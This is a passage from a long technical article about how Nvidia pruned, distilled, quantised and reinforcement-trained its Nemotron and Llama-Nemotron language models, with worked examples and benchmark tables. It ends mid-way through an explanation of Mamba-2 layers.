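The team tried two ways to measure how much a whole layer mattered. One was to remove the layer and check how much worse the model predicted text. The other was to compute 1 minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, which is close to zero when the layer barely changes its input.

Narrowing the layers worked better than removing them. In a trial that cut the 15B model roughly in half and retrained it on 1.8 billion tokens, the narrowed version reached a loss of 2.049. A version with 16 of its 32 layers removed had a higher loss, 2.155, even though it kept more parameters (9.4 billion against 7.7 billion). A mixture of both methods did best right after the cut, but the narrowed model overtook it after about 0.8 billion tokens of retraining, so choosing a design before retraining would have been a mistake.

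Minitron 4B keeps all 32 layers. Its channels fell from 6,144 to 3,072, its heads per layer from 48 to 24, and its neurons per layer from 24,576 to 9,216. (The model card gives 32 heads, but the size of the published file fits 24.) The team listed 18 possible shapes of about the right size and retrained each one briefly to choose among them. It also cut the model in two stages, first to 8B and then to 4B. With equal computing budgets, the two-stage version scored 42.5% on MMLU and a version cut in one step scored 37.8%.

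Nvidia kept the 15B model's full multilingual vocabulary when it pruned the model to 4B. The vocabulary accounts for about 1.57 billion parameters (2 × 256,000 × 3,072), over a third of the small model. Nvidia then trained the small model to play characters in English.

### Retraining by distillation

A freshly pruned model predicts text badly. To repair it, the team ran the same text through the 15B model (the teacher) and the pruned one (the student) and compared the probabilities they gave to every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the l positions in the text:

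L = (1/l) Σₖ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log [pₜ(v) / pₛ(v)],

where pₜ(v) and pₛ(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v at position k. It is zero when the two agree completely.

Suppose the text so far is "The mechanic opened the". The teacher gives 60% to "hatch", 30% to "door" and 10% to a third word, and the student gives 30%, 30% and 40%. The loss at this position is 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 = 0.28. Ordinary training would use only the word that came next. If that was "hatch", nothing in this example would show the student that "door" was also likely. With distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the candidates, so it needs less text.

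The team tested this by training several 4B models with the same amount of computation. One that started from random parameters scored 24.4% on MMLU, no better than guessing. A pruned model with ordinary training scored 24.6%, so pruning alone didn't help on this test. With distillation, the pruned model scored 37.8%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, the three scored 46.2%, 50.9% and 51.0%, in the same order, so most of the gain came from pruning.

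The finished Minitron models did much better, with 94 billion tokens of retraining each. Muralidharan and colleagues report these scores (all in per cent):

| Test | Nemotron-4 15B | Minitron 8B | Minitron 4B | Nemotron-3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 84.6 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
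| HumanEval (Python) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

The 4B model kept 88% of its teacher's MMLU score but only half of its maths score, which is a reasonable trade-off for a game character who talks about robots. It was unremarkable at maths and code among small models of the time. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 55% in maths and 50% in code.

Better data probably explains much of the rise from 42.5% in the trial to 58.6% in the finished model, since the number of tokens was about the same. The final runs started from the finished 15B model and added the better sources and benchmark-style questions from that model's last stage of training.

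The advertised saving is "up to 40×" fewer training tokens, which matches the ratio between these 94 billion and the 3.8 trillion that Nvidia used for Nemotron-3 8B. The saving for the whole family is smaller because the 15B model still needs full training. A training step takes 4.4 units of computation for the 15B model, 2.5 for the 8B and 1.2 for the 4B. Training all three from scratch on equal amounts of text would take 8.1 units per step. With pruning, the total is 4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40, or about 4.5, which is 1.8 times less. This leaves out the computation for running the teacher, which is small at a fortieth of the tokens. A developer who wants only a 4B model and has no larger one to start from wouldn't save anything.

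Nvidia also advertised MMLU scores up to 16% better than training from scratch. That figure matches Minitron 8B's lead over Nemotron-3 8B, an older model trained on older data, so it overstates the method's benefit. The trials with equal computation are better evidence, though they were short.

The scores after instruction training matter more for a talking mechanic. The team fine-tuned Minitron 4B on the mostly synthetic conversations it had used for Nemotron-4 340B. This version scored 53.1% on a function-calling test, ahead of Meta's Llama 3 8B at 50.5%. It scored 41.1% on questions about supplied documents, ahead of Google's Gemma 2B at 33.3%. It also beat Gemma 2B in conversation, scoring 6.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The newer Gemma 2 2B scored higher, at 7.44, when Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) tested it a month later in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*. The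 model in the game had extra training on character dialogue, so its scores may differ.

### How it fitted into 2 GB

A graphics card has to hold the game's images and the language model in the same memory. Minitron 4B has 4.19 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 8.38 GB, and Nvidia's full download on Hugging Face is 8.39 GB. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's first AI NPC debuts in Mecha BREAK*, the weakest card that could run the demo's model is the RTX 2060, which usually has 6 GB of memory in total.

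Nvidia therefore quantised the model, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At four bits each, enough for only 16 different values, 4.19 billion parameters take up 2.1 GB. The file format also stores a 16-bit scale factor for every 32 parameters, and the software multiplies the 4-bit values by it to recover approximations of the originals. The scale factors add half a bit per parameter and bring the total to 2.36 GB. The compressed download is 2.29 GB, so Nvidia's figure of "approximately 2 GB" is a little low but fair.

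Conversation also takes up memory. Pruning didn't change the number of layers or of stored keys and values, so the KV cache is as large as the 15B model's, at 67 megabytes for 512 tokens and about half a gigabyte for 4,096. Nvidia warned developers that the longer setting might take several gigabytes more, presumably because of temporary storage during computation, so the 2 GB figure is realistic only for short exchanges.

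### One model with two names

Nvidia announced the model as Nemotron-4 4B Instruct and renamed it Nemotron-Mini 4B Instruct almost at once. The announcement on Nvidia's gaming site uses the old name, while a nearly identical version on its company blog uses the new one. Nvidia's download page already listed the file for game developers under the new name on 22 August 2024, during the week of the fair. In Nvidia's documentation, *nemotron-mini-4b-instruct* still lists the version as "Nemotron-4-4B-instruct".

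According to Nvidia's model card on Hugging Face, *Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct*, the model descends from Minitron-4B-Base, which in turn came from Nemotron-4 15B, a model Nvidia trained itself. It doesn't descend from Meta's Llama, though it is easy to confuse with Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, which Nvidia published in the same month.

Sreenivas and colleagues made that other model by applying the Minitron method to Llama 3.1 8B, and they also compressed Mistral NeMo from 12B to 8B. Nvidia didn't have the text Meta and Mistral had used to train the original models, and distillation works less well on text that is unfamiliar to the teacher. The team therefore first trained each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of Nvidia's data. According to the paper, the Llama version needed 150 times fewer training tokens than its teacher (94 billion against 15 trillion). The ratio falls to about 77 if the teacher's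 extra training is included.

The Llama experiment also shows how much accuracy a model can lose when layers are removed. A version with half the layers ran 2.7 times as fast as the original, while a narrowed version ran 1.8 times as fast. But the shallow version scored 16.8% on school maths, against 41.2% for the narrow one and 48.6% for the original. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that, even after further training, the shallow model recovered only about half of the original's maths accuracy. Nvidia's own instruction-tuned version did much better, with 71.1% against 83.8% for Llama's, so good data in later training can restore much of the lost accuracy. Other developers have since used the approach, for example to compress a Polish language model in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026).

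### What happened in real games

Mecha Break came out on 1 July 2025 (Games Press, *Mecha BREAK Launches Globally Today*, 2025), almost certainly without the AI mechanic. The studio had ruled out the mechanic within days of the demo, after people on social media criticised the use of AI. A spokesperson told Niche Gamer that the game would launch with "real human voice-acted characters" (*Mecha Break shows tech demo with Nvidia ACE AI*), and another told The Verge that the AI "isn't in the final game" (*Mecha Break developers say Nvidia's AI NPC tech isn't shipping*). Both statements predate the launch, but nothing suggests that the studio changed its mind.

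Loynds found the mechanic's voice "a little eerie" but was fascinated by how fast the player got through the menus. A writer for The Verge who tried an earlier ACE demo in January 2024 complained of delays, misunderstandings and characters who "didn't feel like real people". That demo came before the 4B model, so the complaints aren't evidence of how well the mechanic worked.

ACE did reach players in PUBG, an online shooter from the Korean company Krafton. At the CES trade fair in January 2025, Nvidia announced PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for the game. Palumbo's *NVIDIA ACE to Power Dynamic AI Characters, Companions, and Bosses* reported that it used the 8B model that Sreenivas and colleagues had cut down from Mistral NeMo. By the public test of 17–30 June 2026, the model had shrunk to 2B. Krafton's developers explain in Nvidia's *Q&A* that cloud models answered too slowly in a firefight and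 that PUBG leaves little graphics memory free. An 8B model with four-bit parameters would need more than 4 GB, half the memory of the smallest graphics card Krafton wanted to support. PUBG Ally's voice also runs on the PC, unlike the voice in Mecha Break.

Krafton's design limits the language model to conversation and planning, while an ordinary game program handles aiming, movement and other reflexes. The model fetches the facts it needs, such as how many bullets are left, through function calls instead of relying on its memory of earlier turns. Krafton also restricted the test to one map. In a second round of distillation, the 2B model learned from example answers produced by a larger model, which had a long description of that map and its items in its prompt.

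Krafton says that players in its trials liked that the teammate replied quickly and remembered their favourite weapons. Outside reactions were less favourable. Allan (2026), in *'I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce'*, reported widespread scepticism on the day the test began. Carcasole (2026), in *You Can Play PUBG Duos with the NVIDIA ACE-Powered PUBG Ally*, saw some use for beginners but asked why anyone would want fewer humans in a game about beating other people. This objection applies less to single-player games. An adviser for Total War: Pharaoh answers strategy questions by searching more than 1,200 tables of game data, and EndeNews (2026), in *Nvidia ACE trifft Creature-Collecting*, reported in August that Aniimo, a creature-collecting game, would let players chat with their monsters.

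Nemotron-Mini seems to have seen little further use in games. A studio needed a separate commercial licence from Nvidia to sell a game with the on-device package. Nvidia's archive of earlier ACE models lists a small Llama and three Mistral-based Minitrons but not Nemotron-Mini, and since June 2026 Nvidia's plugins for the Unreal game engine have come with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Nvidia kept using the compression method in its own line, and later made *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* by pruning and distilling the 9B Nano 2.

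## The models built on Meta's Llama

In August 2024 Nvidia was using Llama 3.1 8B only as a test case for its Minitron compression method. By October it was building its main Nemotron releases on Llama, and it continued to do so into the spring of 2025. Meta had pretrained the Llama models on about 15 trillion tokens and published the weights. Nvidia then worked on how the models answered, how fast they ran and, from 2025, how they reasoned.

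Nvidia's own experiments gave it good reasons to switch to Llama. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried several starting points for a new reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did better than Nemotron-4 340B, which is almost five times its size. Llama 3.1 also had a context length of 128,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 for Nvidia's own models. Adapting it took little training. Nvidia rebuilt the 70B model with less than 50 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what Meta had used.

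### Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct

The first major release, in October 2024, kept Llama's architecture and changed only its answers. Nvidia started with human judgements it already had from the HelpSteer2 annotators, whose marks had trained the 340B reward model. The annotators had also compared the two answers to each prompt directly, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction, with no option for a tie. When two answers had the same mark for helpfulness, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons contain information missing from the marks. Wang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed, which left 7,118 pairs.

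They first trained a reward model to predict the helpfulness marks and then trained it further on the comparisons, with the loss

−m log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where r is the model's score for an answer, σ is the same function as in the DPO loss for Nemotron-4 340B, and m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly people preferred the better answer. Suppose the model scores the better answer one point higher. The loss is 0.31 if people found it slightly better and 0.94 if they found it much better, so training pushes harder to widen the second gap.

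This model scored 93.7% on RewardBench. The team then moved its parameters a little further in the direction they had changed during the comparison stage, which raised the score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models at the time. The lead over the next model was only 0.3 points, and the team had used RewardBench scores to choose between versions. The team later learned that 42 of its prompts partly overlapped with the benchmark's, and removing them lowered the score by 0.4 points.

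Nvidia trained the chat model with REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. Llama generated four answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to how far its score was above or below the average of the other three. For example, if the scores are −4, −6, −8 and −10 (negative scores are normal for this reward model), the first answer is 4 above the average of the others (−8), and the last is 4 below the average of the others (−6). A penalty kept the model from moving too far from the original Llama.

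The finished model did very well on chat benchmarks, while its scores for knowledge, maths and code barely moved:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena Hard (%) | 55.7 | 85.0 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 38.1 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 52.4 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.22 | 8.98 | 8.74 | 8.81 |
| Average answer (characters) | 1,729 | 2,200 | 1,752 | 1,620 |
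| MMLU (exam questions, %) | 82.2 | 82.4 | – | – |
| GSM8K (school maths, %) | 91.6 | 90.9 | – | – |
| HumanEval (Python, %) | 80.5 | 83.5 | – | – |

### What the chat scores measure

A language model scores the answers in all three chat benchmarks. In Arena Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 500 difficult user requests, more than half of them about code, with those of an older GPT-4. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) lists a preference for long answers and for the judge's own style among the known weaknesses of such judges. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena Hard, found that making answers more detailed raised a model's score unless the scoring corrected for style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) still measured style bias of between 0.10 and 0.76 in uncorrected judges.

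Nvidia's results fit this objection quite well. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama with two other methods, and across the four models the Arena Hard score rises with answer length. The DPO model wrote the shortest answers, at about 1,500 characters, and scored 53%, slightly below the original Llama. The model trained with PPO, a more elaborate form of reinforcement learning, wrote answers of 1,843 characters and scored 59%. The REINFORCE model wrote 2,200 characters and scored 85%.

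But length can't be the whole explanation. Claude reached 79% with the shortest answers in the table, and the Nemotron model gained almost 20 points on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. AlpacaEval doesn't correct for headings, bullet points or a friendly tone, so some of that gain may still come from style.

The model gained 0.2 points on MMLU and lost 0.7 in school maths, so it knew about as much as before and calculated about as well. The three-point difference in Python amounts to five of HumanEval's 164 problems. So the model hadn't overtaken GPT-4o in general ability, even though its Arena Hard ranking might suggest it had. Wang and colleagues warned that GPT-4 Turbo was probably too weak to rank models at this level.

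A model can still become more useful without learning anything new. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the original Llama, GPT-4o and Claude all answered two. The Nemotron model began with "A sweet question!", listed the letters one by one and correctly answered three. Listing the letters made the answer longer and also helped the model count. This is only one example, but it shows why the length of an answer is hard to separate from its quality.

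### Puzzle

Even at eight bits per parameter, a 70B model fills 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving little room for the KV cache. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) set out to make it fit comfortably on one H100.

Minitron had made every layer narrower by the same amount. Puzzle decides separately for each of Llama's 80 blocks. A block consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward network (FFN), the part that processes each token on its own. The team allowed six versions of the attention layer, from the original down to none at all, and nine of the FFN, including widths of 87%, 50% and 10%. That gives 54 combinations per block and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models. Nobody could train even a tiny fraction of them, so Puzzle estimates their quality from the individual parts:

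1. Train the parts. Each cheaper variant receives the input that the original part would receive and learns to reproduce the original block's output. The loss is the squared error divided by the error of an output of all zeros, so a perfect copy scores 0. This local distillation needs only about a billion tokens, and all the variants can train at the same time. Training attention and FFN variants separately means at most 15 variants per block instead of 54.
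2. Measure the memory and time each variant needs on the processor that will run the model.
3. Score the damage. Put one variant into an otherwise unchanged Llama and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new next-token probabilities and the original ones.
4. Choose one variant for every block so that the total damage is as small as possible within the limits on memory and speed.
5. Retrain the assembled model with the original Llama as its teacher.

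Step 4 is an integer programming problem, which means that each choice is all or nothing. Let x(i, j) be 1 if block i uses variant j and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ damage(i, j) · x(i, j)

subject to exactly one variant per block and

Σᵢ Σⱼ [parameters(i, j) + b · cache(i, j)] · x(i, j) ≤ memory limit,

where b is the number of conversations the processor handles at once. Similar conditions set a minimum throughput or a maximum delay. An ordinary solver finds a good solution in seconds.

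A toy model with three blocks shows how this works. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the memory a variant needs and the damage it does:

| Block | Original | Medium variant | Small variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 GB, 0 | 6 GB, 0.04 | 3 GB, 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 GB, 0 | 6 GB, 0.10 | 3 GB, 0.30 |
| 3 | 10 GB, 0 | 6 GB, 0.01 | 3 GB, 0.03 |

The original needs 30 GB, and the limit is 20 GB. Using the medium variant everywhere would take 18 GB and do 0.15 of damage. The best of the 27 combinations is the medium variant of block 1, the original block 2 and the small variant of block 3. It takes 19 GB and does only 0.07 of damage, because shrinking block 3 is nearly harmless and frees enough memory to keep block 2 unchanged.

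A simpler method gives each block an equal share of the memory, starts with the block that is easiest to replace, and passes any leftover memory to the next. Each share here is 6.7 GB, so this method picks the medium variant three times and ends up with 0.15. Bercovich and colleagues tried the simpler method on Llama 3.1 70B. At the same throughput and before any retraining, the resulting model scored 70.7% on MMLU, compared with 78.4% for the solver's model.

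Adding up the damage assumes that the changes don't affect one another, although every altered block passes slightly wrong inputs to the next. Retraining on 45 billion tokens repaired much of the damage and raised the MMLU score to 80.2%, against 81.7% for the original Llama. Retraining did not make up for a poor selection of parts. After 10 billion tokens, a model with parts drawn at random from the same library scored 66.0%, compared with 79.7% for the solver's choice.

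The resulting model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-51B, kept the middle blocks almost intact, and most of its savings in attention computation came from the later ones. Its benchmark scores averaged 98.4% of the original's. The largest loss was in summarising English news, where it scored 93.4% as high as the original. It ran 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast per processor, depending on prompt and answer length.

Nvidia later repeated the process on Llama 3.3 70B, with the same limits, to make the 49B model behind Llama Nemotron Super. Because the 51B model had performed worse on texts longer than 64,000 tokens, the team added 10 billion tokens of training on long texts. Nvidia advertised Super as five times as fast as Llama 3.3 70B, but that figure is for each model running on a single H100, where Llama runs badly. When Llama runs on four processors, the best arrangement for it, Super is about 2.2 times as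 fast per processor.

### FFN Fusion

Nvidia built Llama Nemotron Ultra from Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. Puzzle reduced it to 253 billion parameters, small enough to run on one server with eight H100s, and removed so many attention layers that 50 blocks in a row contained only FFNs. In *FFN Fusion*, Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025) found that most of these could run in parallel.

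Normally the second of two FFNs works on the output of the first:

y₁ = x + F₁(x), then y₂ = y₁ + F₂(y₁).

Fusion gives both the same input:

y = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x).

The two FFNs now form a single, wider one, with their parameters side by side. Its result is close to the original when each FFN changes its input only slightly. If x is 10, F₁ adds 1% of its input and F₂ adds 2%, then running them in sequence gives 10.302 and fusing them gives 10.3. The team confirmed that the FFNs in these stretches make small changes. In the 49B model, reversing their order did about as little harm as fusing them.

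Fusion saves time because eight processors share the work of each layer and have to exchange results before the next layer can start. The team fused 49 of the 50 FFNs into four wide ones and left out the last, since tests on the smaller model had shown that fusing the final FFN did more harm. Fusion lowered the MMLU score from 84.2% to 82.8%, and distillation then raised it to 85.2%.

For a single user on this server, Llama 405B generated 41 tokens per second, the Puzzle version 63, and the fused version 71. Puzzle accounts for most of the advertised 1.71x speedup, and fusion adds 12% to the Puzzle version's speed.

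### Training the Llama Nemotron models to reason

Speed matters more for a reasoning model because it writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 had made this approach prominent in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. Nvidia announced its Llama Nemotron family that month and released the three models, Nano, Super and Ultra, in March and April. Super and Ultra used the compressed designs, while Nano kept the design of Llama 3.1 8B. Nvidia's report, *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), describes how the models learned to reason, largely by imitating R1.

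For maths, Nvidia collected problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition maths. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model extracted the problems and their final answers, and Nvidia removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and anything too similar to a known benchmark. R1 then attempted each problem 16 times, and Nvidia kept only the attempts that reached the expected answer. When the forum had no usable answer, Nvidia used the most common answer among R1's attempts, so some of the solutions it kept were not checked against an independent answer.

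The code pipeline produced about 488,000 Python solutions to 28,904 questions from programming contests. Performance kept improving as Nvidia increased the training examples from 25,000 to 736,000, which contradicts the claim, popular at the time, that a small set of good examples is enough to teach reasoning. Qwen models generated some of the science questions from topics that Nemotron-4 340B had listed. For general requests, the reward model from the 70B project selected the best of R1's answers.

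The whole set has about 33 million examples, two thirds of them in maths. Only about 3.9 million contain reasoning. Most of the others are direct answers from ordinary chat models. Nvidia needed these answers for the reasoning switch described below.

Supervised training worked very well for Nano, the smallest model. DeepSeek had also trained Llama 3.1 8B on R1's output, so the two models can be compared fairly directly. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, Nano scored 61.3% and DeepSeek's version scored 50.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nano scored 54.1% and DeepSeek's version scored 49.0%.

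Super's results were more mixed. It beat DeepSeek's 70B model on GPQA Diamond, 66.7% to 65.2%, but lost to it on the 2024 AIME, 67.5% to 70.0%. Alibaba's smaller QwQ-32B scored 79.5% on the AIME. Super was far behind both models in programming, which Nvidia attributed to an earlier version of the training data.

After supervised training, Ultra came close to R1 but didn't pass it. Nvidia concluded that imitating a teacher model limits how good the student can become. It had concluded the opposite a year earlier with Nemotron-4 340B, but pretraining was still improving that model between training rounds. Ultra had no comparable source of improvement, so Nvidia turned to reinforcement learning.

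### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A reward model can give high scores to answers that only look good. Maths problems with known solutions don't need one, because a program can compare the final answer with the solution and give a reward of 1 or 0. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly documented chat models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this method.

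RLVR specifies where the reward comes from. How the model learns from it is a separate choice, and Nvidia used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, with rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer then gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are correct, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer to a hard question and strongly discourages a rare wrong answer to an easy one. When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO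 that discards such groups.

Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. Let ρ be the probability the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. Training increases the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A],

where "clip" keeps ρ within a small distance ε of 1. Once a token in a good answer has become more likely by that margin, the model gains nothing by raising it further in the same round. A separate penalty discourages drifting too far from the starting model.

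PPO, the older standard method, estimates the expected reward with a second model, usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. This saved considerable memory for Ultra, whose parameters alone take up about 500 gigabytes in 16-bit precision.

Nvidia applied this stage only to Ultra, because computing time was limited and early experiments suggested that smaller models gained more from imitation. To filter out easy questions, Nvidia had Super try each one eight times and dropped those it got right at least three quarters of the time. Training moved from easier questions to harder ones. Each round used 72 questions, with 16 answers to each. Training took roughly ten days on 576 H100s, or about 140,000 processor-hours.

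The RLVR rewards were not fully objective. Some reference answers were whole sentences or paragraphs, so Llama 3.3 70B judged whether Ultra's answer matched. Checking for a match is easier than judging quality in general, but Llama could still make mistakes. A second reward depended on whether the reasoning appeared between the right markers.

Super and Ultra then went through shorter training stages. One used a program to check whether the model had followed up to ten detailed instructions, and another used the reward model from the 70B project to improve chat. The chat stage raised Super's Arena Hard score from 69.1% to 88.1%. Nvidia found that improving either chat or instruction-following tended to weaken the other, so it blended several versions of Super as a compromise.

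### Results against DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4

These are the main results for Ultra from *Llama-Nemotron*, in per cent, with reasoning on. The last two columns show Meta's models from April 2025. Meta had announced one of them, Behemoth, but had not released it.

| Test | Ultra before reinforcement learning | Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
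| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 | 73.7 | 69.8 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 | – | – |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 | – | – |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 95.0 | – |
| LiveCodeBench, from August 2024 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench, from October 2024 | 61.8 | 68.1 | – | 49.4 | 43.4 |
| Arena Hard (chat) | – | 87.0 | 92.0 | – | – |

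Ultra clearly beat R1 only in science. Its lead on the AIME was less than 3.3 points in both years, which is the value of one question on the 30-question exam. The two models were about equal in programming, and R1 was better at chat. Ultra's science score may be somewhat inflated, because Nvidia followed the GPQA Diamond score during training and chose between versions partly by their reasoning scores. Nvidia had removed training questions that resembled the benchmark's, so direct copying is unlikely to explain the result.

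The comparison with Llama 4 is uneven because Ultra wrote out long chains of reasoning, while Meta's two models were ordinary chat models. With reasoning off, Ultra scored 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, well below Maverick. Still, a company choosing an open-weight model for hard problems in April 2025 would have had good reason to prefer Ultra, which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked first among open models that month. Models released since then score far higher than all three.

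Ultra was also cheaper to host. R1 needed a server with eight H200s, the larger-memory successor to the H100, while Ultra ran on eight H100s with higher throughput. But Nvidia measured throughput with answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens, and a reasoning model can write many times that. The cost of solving a problem depends on the length of the reasoning as well as the speed. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) note of their own later work, in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to gpt-oss Acceleration*, that doubling the speed gains nothing if the model also writes twice as much.

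### The reasoning switch

Many requests don't need long reasoning, so Nvidia let users turn it off. They do this by putting "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The same model handles both settings, having learned the difference from training examples in which the same question appeared with both, once with R1's reasoning and once with a direct answer from a chat model. In Ultra's reinforcement learning, the reward for correct markers also required them to be absent when reasoning was off. Nvidia described the models as the first open ones with such a switch.

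The scores show where reasoning is worth its cost (in per cent, on / off):

| Test | Nano | Super | Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 61.3 / 3.0 | 67.5 / 16.7 | 80.8 / 20.0 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 95.4 / 36.6 | 96.6 / 74.0 | 97.0 / 80.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 54.1 / 39.4 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 76.0 / 56.6 |
| Function calling | 63.9 / 63.6 | 73.7 / 73.9 | 74.1 / 73.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.3 / 82.1 | 89.2 / 89.0 | 88.9 / 89.5 |

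Reasoning makes an enormous difference in maths but almost none in calling other software or following formatting instructions, so a company can turn it off for those tasks to save tokens. With reasoning off, Nano was worse at maths than the Llama model it came from, which scored 50.4% on MATH-500. Training a small model to reason seems to have weakened its ability to answer directly, so the original Llama was the better choice for quick maths answers.

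### Other base models, and the end of the Llama line

Nvidia also built on other companies' models in the same period. It had trained Mistral NeMo, released in July 2024, with Mistral, and later made PUBG Ally's original 8B model from it. Nvidia also used Llama Nemotron's maths and code data to turn Alibaba's Qwen2.5 into separate specialist models, OpenMath-Nemotron and OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron. These came in several sizes, some smaller than any Llama Nemotron model. They have little in common with the Llama models beyond the name and the training data.

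Puzzle also remained in use after the Llama line ended. In 2026 Bercovich and colleagues used it to cut OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion parameters. On eight H100s, throughput rose by 63% for long texts and 22% for short ones, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Nvidia doesn't seem to have said why it ended the Llama line, but it had at least two likely reasons. Llama 4 was not an obvious improvement for Nvidia, since a model derived from Llama 3.1 had already beaten it on the reasoning tests Nvidia cared about. Every model in the line was also subject to Meta's licence terms.

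By then, Nvidia also had less need of Meta's pretraining, because its own data was probably good enough to train a new model. After compressing Ultra, Nvidia continued pretraining it on 88 billion tokens of data prepared for its own Nemotron-H. Before any training in reasoning, this version scored 80.4% on MATH-500, compared with 69.6% for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model. On RULER, which tests how well models handle long texts, it scored 83.2% at 128,000 tokens, compared with 73.7% for the Llama model.

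Attention was probably the strongest technical reason for Nvidia to move away from Llama. Puzzle had removed half of Ultra's attention layers, but the KV cache for the other half still grew with every token, and reasoning models generate many tokens. In the original Puzzle work, Bercovich and colleagues had suggested that future versions could try state-space models, such as Mamba, as replacement parts. Nvidia instead trained a new model with Mamba layers from the start. It released the first Nemotron-H models in March 2025, while it was still finishing Ultra.

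## Nemotron-H and Nano 2, which replace most attention layers

A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens to solve one problem, and the KV cache grows with each of them. Its size in bytes is

2 × L × H × d × b × n,

where L is the number of attention layers, H the number of key-value sets per layer, d the length of each key or value, b the bytes per number and n the number of tokens so far. The 2 is there because every key comes with a value.

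Nvidia's report on its first hybrids, *Nemotron-H* (2025), gives the dimensions of Nemotron-T-8B, an ordinary Transformer the company trained for comparison. It has 32 attention layers, 8 key-value sets per layer and 128 numbers in each key or value. In 16-bit precision, the keys and values take 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, the same as for Nemotron-4 15B. If a user sends 8,000 tokens and the model writes 16,000 in reply, the cache grows to 3.1 gigabytes. An H100 has about 64 gigabytes left after loading the parameters, enough for 20 such conversations at once. Simultaneous conversations share the work of reading the parameters from memory, so each one costs more when fewer fit. The processor must also read a conversation's whole cache for every new token, so generation slows as the text grows.

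Nemotron-H-8B has only 4 attention layers, so its cache for the same conversation takes up 0.39 gigabytes. Its 24 Mamba-2 layers add about 50 megabytes, however long the text is. More than 140 conversations would fit on the same H100. Below about 440 tokens, though, the hybrid needs more memory than the Transformer, because its Mamba-2 layers take up their 50 megabytes from the start.

### How a Mamba-2 layer works

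Mamba-2 comes from Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*. In Nemotron-H-8B, each Mamba-2 layer has 128 heads, and each head keeps a grid of 128 × 64 numbers called the state. For each new token, a head does the following:

1. It computes five things from the token's representation: the content x (64 numbers), a write address B and a read address C (128 numbers each), a step size Δ, and a gate z for the output.
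2. It blends x with the content of the three tokens before it, which captures short phrases.
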